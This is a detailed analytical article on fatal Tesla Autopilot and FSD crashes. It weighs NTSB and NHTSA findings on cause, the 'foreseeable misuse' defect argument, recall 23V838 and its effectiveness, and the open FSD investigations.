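Tesla argues that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. That may be true. Rivals might learn how Tesla's software works and which version fixed which problem, and a company has a fair claim to keep that from them. Or the harm could come from customers who learn how the software fails and decide not to buy it, which is a much worse reason for secrecy. Four large carmakers accept publication, so it is hard to see why it would be so harmful to Tesla, although Tesla has many more crashes to describe than they do.

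Electrek also complains that Tesla releases crash data selectively. After the crash in Katy, Texas, the company quickly released data showing that the driver had overridden the system, but in other fatal crashes it has released nothing. The details the public sees are therefore likely to favour Tesla, even if each is accurate.

The senators asked NHTSA why it allows Tesla to redact "all details" of its crashes. This overstates the redactions, since the town, the month and the speed of the car usually remain visible. NHTSA says federal law stops it from publishing information under a properly filed confidentiality claim until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim. The senators took this to mean that the agency could reject Tesla's claims but has chosen not to. In May 2026 NHTSA wrote only that it would keep reviewing whether it could release more.

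### How Electrek matches reports to named crashes

The visible parts of each report are enough for an outsider to identify the crash. Electrek found the federal reports on the crashes in Buena Vista Township and Moraine this way.

The visible parts of a report include the town, month, car model, road type, speed before the crash and time of day. Tesla gives the time in UTC, so Electrek first converts it to local time and compares it with the time in the police account. It then checks that the town and car match, that someone died, and that no other crash that month fits the report.

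For example, on 22 August 2026, a Tesla heading south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. It then continued into the northbound lanes and struck a Chevrolet SUV, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver. The state police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance.

New Jersey is four hours behind UTC in August, so the matching report should have a time close to 12:31. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, identified a report for a 2021 Model Y that marked the system "Verified Engaged". Electrek explains elsewhere that this label means Tesla confirmed from its own telemetry that the system was active.

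The Vineland match is more convincing than most because Electrek identified the crash before it appeared in the federal data. Electrek found it in news reports and noted that it was missing from the data. The report then appeared in NHTSA's next release, marked as fatal. This is some evidence that Electrek can recognise a likely case before it sees Tesla's report. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other crashes Electrek had flagged that never appeared, and its project page doesn't give that number.

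Tesla had marked the system as verified in eight of the nine crashes that Electrek had matched by 15 October, and only as reported in the ninth, on Interstate 35 in Missouri. One of the eight was in Batavia, Illinois, where a Model Y turned left at an intersection and hit a pickup, killing a passenger in the Tesla. Tesla reported that the system was on during the turn, so the car was probably running FSD. Local prosecutors are reviewing the case.

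In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three additions to the list, which would bring it to 12. That is still a small part of the file, which already contained 40 fatal Tesla crashes in August 2025.

The method works best in small towns like Vineland, where a fatal Tesla crash is likely to be the only one that month. A report from Los Angeles might fit several crashes, and Electrek would have to leave it unmatched. The method also needs a news story detailed enough to compare with the report, and it can't find crashes that Tesla hasn't reported or has reported with the injuries unknown. The 12 crashes are therefore not a representative sample of deaths with the system on, and they can't support an estimate of how often a particular kind of crash happens.

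Even a certain match doesn't establish what caused the crash. In Clute, Texas, a 23-year-old man died when his Model 3 left the road and ended up in a park's swimming pool. Police thought he might have had a medical emergency. Tesla's report adds that the system was on and that the car was going 104 mph, which the public hadn't known, but the visible parts of the report don't show whether he was pressing the accelerator. Electrek is asking the agencies that investigated the matched crashes for their records, partly to learn whether police received Tesla's raw telemetry or only the company's interpretation of it.

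## What crash investigations found about cause

When Tesla marks a fatal crash "Verified Engaged", it confirms only that its system was on at impact or had been on within the 30 seconds before. Altman's phrase, "related to Autopilot", can mean just that, but many people will take it as a stronger claim. They may think Autopilot contributed to the crash, for example by steering the wrong way, failing to detect an obstacle or making it easy for the driver to stop watching the road, or that the person would still be alive if the car hadn't had Autopilot.

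The car's logs usually show whether Autopilot was on. To find out whether it contributed to the crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the car and the driver each did in the last seconds. It is harder still to determine whether the person who died would have lived without Autopilot, because the answer depends on what would have replaced it. The same driver, steering by hand, might have watched the road or might still have looked at his phone.

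A death can also depend on Autopilot merely because it affected the car's timing, without Autopilot being at fault. In the Turlock crash, a driver going the wrong way hit a Tesla head-on while Autopilot was holding the Tesla's speed. If a human had been driving the Tesla slightly faster or slower, the two cars might never have met at that spot.

The NTSB's reports are the most useful evidence on cause. For each crash, the board publishes a "probable cause", which can combine the failures of several people, and lists contributing factors separately. It doesn't assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board investigated three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019 and found that Autopilot's design had played a part in each. It identified a change that would most likely have saved the driver in only one of the three, and that change was to a roadside crash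 cushion.

### A truck across the road in Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, aged 40, was driving a Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked before the Tesla went under the trailer at 74 mph. The impact tore off the roof and killed him.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). In those 37 minutes, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime.

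Brown disregarded Tesla's instruction to keep his hands on the wheel at all times, but he always did enough to stop Autopilot's warnings before the second, louder chime. The system therefore never began slowing the car to a halt. At highway speed, it waited between one and five minutes before displaying the first message, and a brief touch of the wheel reset the timer.

Brown last used the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. After the Tesla came over a rise in the road, he and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The NTSB concluded that either man had time to prevent the crash. It found no sign that Brown was tired, drunk or on drugs. It also found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but could not be certain because two of his devices were too badly damaged.

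The car never detected the truck. Tesla had designed its emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it didn't work for vehicles crossing the car's path. None of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed braking for crossing traffic either, at least up to their 2016 models. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its own investigation of Autopilot without finding a defect.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". This is consistent with NHTSA's finding that the system had worked as designed, because the NTSB objected to the design itself, which let Brown use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic although Tesla's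 manual said that Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps.

It seems likely that Brown would have lived without Autopilot, because a driver who has to steer also has to look at the road and is unlikely to miss a truck for ten seconds. The NTSB did not say that he would have lived, however. The truck would still have turned, and Brown, who had eight speeding violations in about five years, might well have been driving just as fast. It is much more certain that he would have lived if the truck had waited.

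The truck driver got a traffic citation. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana, but the NTSB couldn't determine whether it had impaired him, and the officer who oversaw the blood test saw no signs of impairment. He refused to speak to NTSB investigators.

Tesla changed the warnings that September so that a driver who got three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until he restarted the car. If that rule had applied in May and Brown had driven the same way, he would probably have been steering for himself when he reached the truck. That is some evidence that the old design made a difference, although a driver who knew about the lockout might have touched the wheel more often.

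### The same kind of crash in Delray Beach

Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 hit a crossing truck on another Florida highway, US 441 in Delray Beach. It was still dark, and the driver, a 50-year-old man, was on his usual route to work. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop, and pulled across the road at about 11 mph. The Tesla hit the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone and went underneath, killing the driver.

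The driver had been using Autopilot for less than ten seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that he turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Autopilot gave no warning because, at that speed, the first warning would have come only after about 25 seconds.

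A stricter lockout for drivers who ignore warnings would therefore have made no difference here, but preventing Autosteer from turning on along that road might have. US 441 had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash, and according to Tesla's manual, the system was for roads without cross traffic. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to build in such limits, and only Tesla hadn't formally replied.

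Tesla did argue to the NTSB during another investigation that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it, and that Autopilot is safe on these roads "as long as the driver remains attentive and ready to take control".

Much of the dispute over Autopilot deaths is about that condition. If drivers stop paying attention purely by choice, then Autopilot was on in these two crashes but contributed little beyond failing to detect the trucks. But if a car that steers itself predictably leads people to stop watching, their inattention is partly a result of the design. The NTSB took the second view, citing research and its own investigations to argue that people are poor at monitoring automation. That research supports the argument better than the two crashes do, since they can't show how often drivers stop watching.

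As at Williston, the board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors was longer this time and included Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to restrict where the system could be used, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers had such restrictions.

It is less clear than at Williston that the driver would have lived if he had been steering for himself. A security camera recorded another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck started across only after that. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. But he would have had far less time than Brown and would have had to judge the truck's movement in the dark. The driver's wife said he had been vigilant when she rode with him while Autopilot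 was on.

Other carmakers' systems have these weaknesses too. In its overview of driving automation, the NTSB writes that partial automation in general has "considerable limitations in detecting hazards". In 2026 it asked Ford to improve how its cars monitor drivers and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

### Steering toward a barrier in Mountain View

In the two Florida crashes Autopilot failed to react to someone else's mistake. In Mountain View, California, it steered the car into danger itself.

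On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving a Model X south on US Highway 101. He was approaching a point where a carpool lane leaves the highway on the left. A widening triangle of pavement called a gore, where no one is supposed to drive, separated that lane from his. A concrete barrier with a crash cushion in front stood at the far end of the gore.

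The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's logs:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10 to 6 | The Tesla followed another car at about 65 mph, 83 feet behind it. Huang had set the cruising speed to 75 mph. |
| 5.9 | Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, toward the gore. The car detected no hands on the wheel from here on. |
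| 3.9 | The Tesla was fully inside the gore and no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to speed up from 62 mph toward 75. |
| 0 | It hit the crash cushion at 70.8 mph. Huang hadn't braked or steered away, and the car had given no collision warning. |

The collision warning and emergency braking didn't work because Tesla hadn't designed them to detect a crash cushion. The NTSB blamed the steering on limitations in the software that processed the camera images. The line on the right of the gore, which should have kept the car in its lane, had faded and was harder to see than the line on the left.

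A driver's hands can rest on the wheel without turning it enough to register, so the car's logs don't prove that Huang had let go. But a game was open on his phone at the time, and in the 11.5 minutes before the crash the phone used about as much data as online play requires. The phone's logs showed that the game was active during his drive to work every workday that week. The NTSB couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving. The board concluded that the game had "likely" distracted him.

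Huang knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". In the car's logs, the NTSB found two earlier incidents, on 27 February and 19 March, in which Autosteer had turned left in what appeared to be the same place. Each time, his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds.

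Those two mornings are strong evidence that the fault was in the system, since it recurred when the driver was paying attention. They also show that an attentive driver could correct it, and that Huang had reason to be careful there. In its probable cause, the board listed Autopilot's steering first and then Huang's lack of response, due to distraction and overreliance. It added that Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" had contributed. On that road the car would have waited three minutes before telling him to hold the wheel, but the fatal crash took only six seconds to unfold.

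The case that Autopilot made the difference is stronger for this crash than for the other two. A man who drove this route several times a week probably would not have steered into the barrier himself. But people do make that mistake. Eleven days earlier, the driver of a 2010 Toyota Prius had gone into the same gore at more than 75 mph and hit the same cushion.

A Prius had hit the same crash cushion before Huang did, and its driver survived. The cushion collapsed to absorb that impact, as designed, and was still crushed when Huang hit it. The California Highway Patrol had failed to report the damage, and the state's transportation department was slow to make such repairs. The NTSB concluded that Huang "most likely would have survived" if the cushion had been working.

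So there were at least three ways in which Huang might have lived: if the car had kept to its lane, if he had been watching, or if the state had repaired the cushion. It makes no sense to divide the death between them as though the shares had to add up to one, because each failure may have been necessary. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, put it in a similar way, blaming the tragedy on what happens "when all of these combine", as The Almanac reported. Someone who counts Huang's death as caused by Autopilot isn't wrong, but someone could count it with equal justice as a death from distracted driving or from a neglected crash cushion. (Huang's family sued Tesla, which settled in 2024.)

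A camera software update might also have prevented Huang's crash. Tesla had released it nine days earlier and tried 13 times to send it to his car, but the connection was too poor. The NTSB didn't say whether the new version would have kept the car in its lane.

### An overridden system in Katy

The June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, happened five months after Altman's post and involved FSD, so the death wasn't strictly an Autopilot death. But the crash is a good test of how much we can conclude about cause from the fact that the system was on.

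On the evening of 19 June, a Model 3 was heading east on a residential street that ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver said that driver assistance was on and told police that he had passed out while using it, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, replied for the company that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator. He wrote on X that the driver had reached 73 mph and kept the pedal down even after the crash. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported the statement, along with Musk's remark that FSD "drives slowly through neighbourhood streets".

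On 15 July the NTSB published preliminary findings that support Tesla on the main point. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned on FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had charged him with one count of manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy reported. Avila's family has sued him and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

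The NTSB described its information on the Katy crash as preliminary and the probable cause as undetermined. Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame, which is a fair reading. The Next Web's summary incorrectly stated that the NTSB had said the driver caused the crash. The board took between 11 and 23 months to finish its reports on Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach. At that pace, its final report on Katy will come no earlier than May 2027.

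The NTSB still hasn't said publicly how long before the crash the driver pressed the accelerator, or whether he or the software was steering as the car went through the junction. Both bear on the cause. Pressing the accelerator doesn't necessarily turn the whole system off. In Brown's car, for instance, a driver could use the pedal to exceed the speed Autopilot had set, and Autopilot resumed controlling the speed when he released it. FSD in a 2025 car may work differently.

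If the driver pressed the accelerator on purpose or mistook it for the brake, FSD probably contributed little. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which could mean he was impatient with how cautiously the car drove, but the searches don't show what he did that evening. If he did pass out with his foot on the accelerator, Tesla would have to explain why its driver monitoring didn't keep the car from reaching more than twice the speed limit.

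### Stopped cars in Lake Mary and Mesa

Much less is public about two crashes in which a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was standing still. The October 2025 crash that the volunteers' spreadsheet lists as "Semi hits parked Tesla" killed a 43-year-old man in the Tesla on Interstate 4 in Lake Mary, Florida. State troopers couldn't explain why he had stopped in a traffic lane. Weeks later, at about 3 a.m., another vehicle ran into the back of the second Model 3 on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, killing the Tesla's driver. Electrek matched both crashes to federal reports in which Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged" and given the car's speed as 0 mph.

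Either car may have braked for no reason, which would be a serious fault, but it could also have stopped without any malfunction. According to the NTSB, if the driver of Brown's car didn't respond to any of the warnings, Autopilot slowed the car to a full stop in its lane and turned on the hazard lights. The board expected this to happen only when a driver was incapacitated or completely unresponsive. Huang's car worked in much the same way. If the 2020 cars did too, Autopilot could have stopped one in fast traffic, as designed, after its driver fell asleep or became ill.

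In that case the design would have contributed to the deaths, because a car stopped in a live lane at night is in great danger. But the drivers might still have died without Autopilot, since someone who loses consciousness at 70 mph in an ordinary car is likely to crash within seconds, perhaps into other people. A system that pulled over to the shoulder would have been safer than either.

The drivers may instead have stopped the cars themselves, or the cars may have stopped behind traffic that then moved on. The drivers who hit the stopped cars also had a part in both crashes, and no public evidence establishes whether they had time to stop. The warnings in each car's log, the pedal data and any video would probably settle most of these questions. Tesla has video of the Mesa crash, according to Electrek, but hasn't released it. Tesla reported that the system was on in these two deaths, and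 nobody outside the company yet has enough evidence to say more.

### What a special crash investigation means

NHTSA examines individual crashes closely through its special crash investigations programme. The Straits Times reported in June 2026 that the agency had opened nearly 50 of these investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen deaths reported. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) gives the exact number of investigations as 46, citing agency records, and says more than a dozen of the crashes were fatal. The fatality figures are compatible because The Straits Times counted deaths and ABC News counted fatal crashes.

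NHTSA chooses a crash for these investigations because it hopes to learn something from it, often before anyone knows what happened. Its choice is not a finding against Tesla, though news stories often treat it as one. NHTSA announced the Katy investigation three days after the crash, about three weeks before the NTSB reported that the driver had overridden FSD. Opening an investigation doesn't even establish that driver assistance was on, since NHTSA needs only to suspect that it was in use.

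The programme also covers other carmakers and subjects other than automation. NHTSA typically opens more than 100 special investigations a year into new technology and other possible safety problems, and earlier ones helped it write the rules on airbags. The nearly 50 investigations of Teslas with driver assistance over ten years average about five a year, which is less than one in twenty of the total.

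NHTSA's special investigators also examined the Williston crash, and in January 2018 they concluded that Brown had neglected to keep control of his car. Four months earlier, the NTSB had concluded from the same 37 minutes of Autopilot use that the design had contributed to the crash.

The two dozen deaths occurred in crashes that NHTSA chose to study, and the agency has never tried to investigate every fatal crash in which a Tesla's driver assistance was on. They therefore can't serve as an official total to compare with Altman's "more than 50". They also aren't a count of deaths that Autopilot caused, since Avila's death is probably included and will remain so whatever the NTSB decides about the accelerator.

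## When drivers' misuse counts as a defect

Joshua Brown's neglect and Autopilot's design could both have contributed to the crash at Williston. But NHTSA must find a safety defect before it can order a recall, and Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible and has been told so in the car. From August 2021 to April 2024, the agency built a case that widespread misuse can be evidence of a defect.

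### The two arguments

Tesla set out its side in the recall report it filed with NHTSA in December 2023. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Autosteer is a Level 2 feature, so whenever it is on, "the driver is the operator of the vehicle".
2. The operator must keep his hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary.
3. The car monitors whether he is doing this. It refuses to turn Autosteer on in some unsuitable conditions, and it may warn him when the feature is struggling.
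4. A driver who stops supervising is therefore misusing the feature, and the resulting crash is his responsibility.

Tesla didn't state the conclusion that bluntly, but it described the whole problem as "driver misuse". NHTSA argued differently when it closed its investigation:

1. A Level 2 system depends on a human supervisor, so its maker should design it to help the driver supervise.
2. Autopilot was easy to turn on and took over a lot of the driving, which gave drivers too much confidence in it.
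3. Its checks on their attention were too weak to make up for that.
4. Drivers predictably stopped paying attention and had crashes that they could have avoided.
5. Tesla could have foreseen this and designed against it, so the weak controls are a defect in the car.

The agency calls this "foreseeable misuse". The idea is familiar from other products. For example, drug companies put child-resistant caps on bottles even though the label already tells parents to keep the pills out of reach.

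NHTSA can accept Tesla's first two premises, and it agrees that the drivers weren't attentive. It disputes the third because a car that monitors attention poorly does little to keep drivers attentive. It also rejects the assumption behind the fourth, that the driver and the manufacturer can't both be responsible for a crash.

Tesla could fairly point out that NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without taking action. But NHTSA wrote at the time that closing the case did not mean it had found Autopilot free of defects, and it reserved the right to act later.

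### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA returned to the question of drivers' misuse in August 2021, when it opened an inquiry after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002, and widened it to cover drivers' attention in general.

Of the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed, its staff studied 446, from early 2018 to August 2022, in depth, using video, data recorders and logs. Their evidence for the other 510, from the following year, was thinner. NHTSA sorted them all as follows:

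| NHTSA's category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | – |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | – |
| Car was running FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
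| Other | 37 | – |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The agency based its findings on the first three rows, which add up to 467 crashes, and set the other 489 aside.

In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver who was looking. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 500 feet. In 19 of those 59, it was visible for ten seconds or more. The driver had less than two seconds in only eight crashes.

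Most drivers made little use of that time. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked only in the last second, and 78% didn't steer or steered only in the last second. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck turning across a rural highway, much as Brown's car had seven years earlier. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

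These numbers are good evidence that the drivers weren't watching, but they don't settle the dispute, because Tesla also assumes this in its argument. NHTSA also gave no comparable figures for people driving by hand, who sometimes crash without braking too.

Better evidence against Tesla is NHTSA's statement that the drivers crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver. If that is right, the car treated drivers as attentive when they hadn't noticed a truck across the road, which casts doubt on Tesla's third premise.

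Perhaps no check on drivers' attention would have been good enough. As an expert quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* said, a driver can have his eyes on the road and be "a million miles away" in his head. It would be unreasonable to call a system defective because some drivers daydream, so a lot depends on whether Tesla could have done better. That is why NHTSA also examined other companies' systems.

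NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that let them do so much. One difference was how the car responded when the driver turned the wheel. Other makers' systems suspended lane-centring and resumed it automatically afterward, while Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. NHTSA thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. A driver who slightly corrected the car's position would have to turn the system back on each time.

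The comparison would be more convincing if NHTSA had published the results for each maker, or had shown that drivers using the other systems had fewer crashes of this kind. Its summary does neither, but it does establish that alternatives to Tesla's design were already on the market.

In 111 crashes, the driver had cancelled Autosteer by accident, and "misuse" is an odd word for that. A firm enough pull on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane while the driver believed Autosteer was still on. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The agency still blamed a combination of disengaged drivers and the design. But some of these drivers may have had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla had told them to, and misunderstood what the car was doing.

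### Thirteen fatal crashes, or 29 deaths

Of the 956 crashes NHTSA reviewed in this investigation, including those it set aside, 29 were fatal. People often misquote that figure as 29 deaths, as the blog flyingpenguin did. In four of the 29 crashes another vehicle was at fault, and seven either had nothing to do with Autopilot or happened when it wasn't fully on.

It is also the wrong number of deaths for that larger group. The 15 fatal crashes that NHTSA studied in depth killed 18 people. The agency didn't give a complete death count for the other 14, but each killed at least one person, so the total is at least 32.

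NHTSA's main figure was 13 fatal frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and in which foreseeable misuse "played an apparent role". This is a much stronger claim than "related to Autopilot", and it covers far fewer deaths than Altman's "more than 50". The two figures don't conflict, because NHTSA reviewed only American crashes between early 2018 and August 2023.

NHTSA wrote "at least 13" because it had too little information to classify four other fatal crashes, some of which may belong with the 13. The word "apparent" also matters, because the agency was looking for a pattern across hundreds of crashes and didn't determine the cause of each death the way the NTSB does.

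### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, including every model it made with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners didn't have to bring their cars in.

Tesla described the defect by writing that, in certain circumstances, the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". On the same form, it estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. But it wrote that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and had decided on a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation.

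Four months later NHTSA wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". That was a generous reading, because Tesla had just put its disagreement on the record. Tesla seems to have accepted the remedy, and enough of the defect description to file the recall paperwork, without accepting that its design had led to anyone's death. It recalled Autopilot for a safety defect but did not admit that the defect had killed people.

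NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in the remedy:

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that he has to steer.
- Away from highways, the car checked attention more strictly as it approached traffic lights and stop signs.
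- It also monitored drivers more closely in the moments after they turned Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. This took three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings appeared in larger text and higher on the screen.

The closer monitoring at the start could have mattered in a crash like the one in Delray Beach, where the driver turned on Autosteer less than ten seconds before impact. But Tesla let drivers keep using Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, even though the NTSB had earlier asked for limits.

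According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or about 99%, by its January 2026 filing. Few recalls that require a garage visit could match that rate, but the update could reach every car without making drivers more attentive.

### Whether the update worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine its doubts about whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons.

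One was that updated cars were still crashing. The agency had identified 20 such crashes, none with a recorded injury or death. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five an accidental override, so all three of the old patterns continued after the update. On its own this is weak evidence, because nobody could expect a software update to prevent every crash among two million cars, and 20 might have been a large improvement or none at all. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the remedy.

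The agency's vehicle research centre compared cars before and after the update, obscuring the camera in the post-update tests, and couldn't identify any difference in when the warnings began. That suggests the update did little to make the first warning come sooner when the camera can't see the driver's face. The result was preliminary, and it doesn't rule out a benefit from the larger text or the week-long suspension.

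Drivers could also decline or undo part of the remedy. On cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Drivers who don't realize they are confused about the controls are unlikely to look for a setting that would help. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had adjusted the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that followed activation.

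Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads and another for cars that stayed at high speed in turn-only lanes. Both dealt with conditions that NHTSA had raised during its investigation. If the updates corrected a safety defect, they arguably belonged in a recall. The agency asked Tesla to justify leaving them out.

Tesla has answered at least part of this, but the public can't read what it wrote. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), the company claimed confidentiality for its entire first response, which arrived on 1 July 2024. In August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until the 28th to submit at least one remaining answer. That appears to be the latest document in the public file. The query still seems to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, and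 NHTSA has published no conclusion on whether the recall worked.

### When watching the road may not be enough

NHTSA excluded FSD from that query but has been investigating it separately, and those cases challenge Tesla's argument in a different way. In the Autopilot crashes, an attentive driver could usually have stopped in time. With FSD, the agency is asking whether the car sometimes gives even an attentive driver too little time or information to step in.

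On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.88 million cars over traffic violations. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most of the 58 were allegations in complaints from the public. Six were crashes that companies reported under the Standing General Order, in which a Tesla on FSD drove through a red light and collided with another vehicle.

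In some of these incidents, the car appears to have stopped at the red light and then set off again. A driver whose car has just stopped has little reason to expect that, and may have only a moment to brake before the car enters the intersection. Other reports describe FSD changing lanes into oncoming traffic with little notice. NHTSA is therefore examining whether such unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision".

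Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which points to a software fault more than to careless drivers. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. In December 2025 the agency sent Tesla a list of questions, and in February it gave the company more time to answer some of them (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). The agency doesn't appear to have published any findings.

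The other investigation concerns how FSD performs when its cameras' view is degraded. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has reduced their visibility. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after four crashes, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that might be related.

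In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the software failed to detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. In other crashes it found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driver can't see what the cameras see and may not know how much glare it takes to blind them, though Tesla could reasonably reply that he can see fog for himself. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or even that they were the ones who had to intervene. The second possibility is harder to believe, given how often Tesla tells drivers to supervise.

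Tesla assessed that an improved version of the software might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also said in April 2025 that it had found a way to count photons directly, which it claimed eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when the improved software had gone out or which cars had it. In the July letter, NHTSA asked for details and for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document isn't public, but its title may refer to Tesla's removal of radar from its system, which began in 2021.

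KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. Investigations don't always lead to recalls. In 2026 the agency closed an earlier case about Teslas that braked suddenly on highways for no visible reason, citing the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it again did not rule out a defect. In the visibility case, it gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to answer eight of its questions, and it doesn't seem to have announced a decision since.

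The two FSD cases together had one recorded death when NHTSA opened or upgraded them. They hardly affect the count Altman quoted, but they bear on whether "the driver must supervise" is still an adequate response to every crash.

### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which the recall didn't change. The agency wrote in 2024 that the word suggests the driver isn't in control, whereas other makers use terms like "assist" or "team" that imply shared work.

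California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged Tesla's marketing as misleading. Its accusation was about what Tesla had told buyers and didn't depend on any particular crash, so it avoided most of the argument about what caused the crashes. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* quotes marketing that Tesla used from May 2021, which described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department maintained that the cars couldn't drive themselves then and still can't.

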